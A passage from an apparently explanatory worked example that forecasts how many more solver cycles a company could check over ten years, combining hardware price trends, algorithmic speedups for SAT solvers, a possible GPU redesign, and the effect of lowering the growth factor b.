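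3. **Convert the speedup into steps.** Ten more cycles take 14 times as long, so b is the tenth root of 14, or 1.3. The faster core then buys between 1.3 and 3 more cycles. Using the 24-fold trend in matrix arithmetic by mistake would have given 12.
4. **Allow for better algorithms.** At Grace's cautious rate of 5% to 15% a year, solvers would become 1.6 to 4 times faster in ten years, which adds two to five cycles. Together with the hardware, that makes a gain of roughly three to eight.

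A redesign needs a separate scenario because it usually brings one jump instead of a steady trend. A GPU version that ran five times as fast for the same cost would add six cycles once, and the search would then follow a different price trend. If memory bandwidth limited the GPU version, another ten years of cheaper hardware would add only two cycles.

A new algorithm that lowered b would matter more than any of these. If b fell from 1.3 to 1.2 with no extra overhead, the company could check 43 cycles with the work that 30 take now. A forecaster can't predict such a discovery from price trends and has to estimate its probability from the history of the field. For SAT, the jumps that Biere and colleagues found every three to five years are a starting point, although most of them were probably much smaller than a drop from 1.3 to 1.2.
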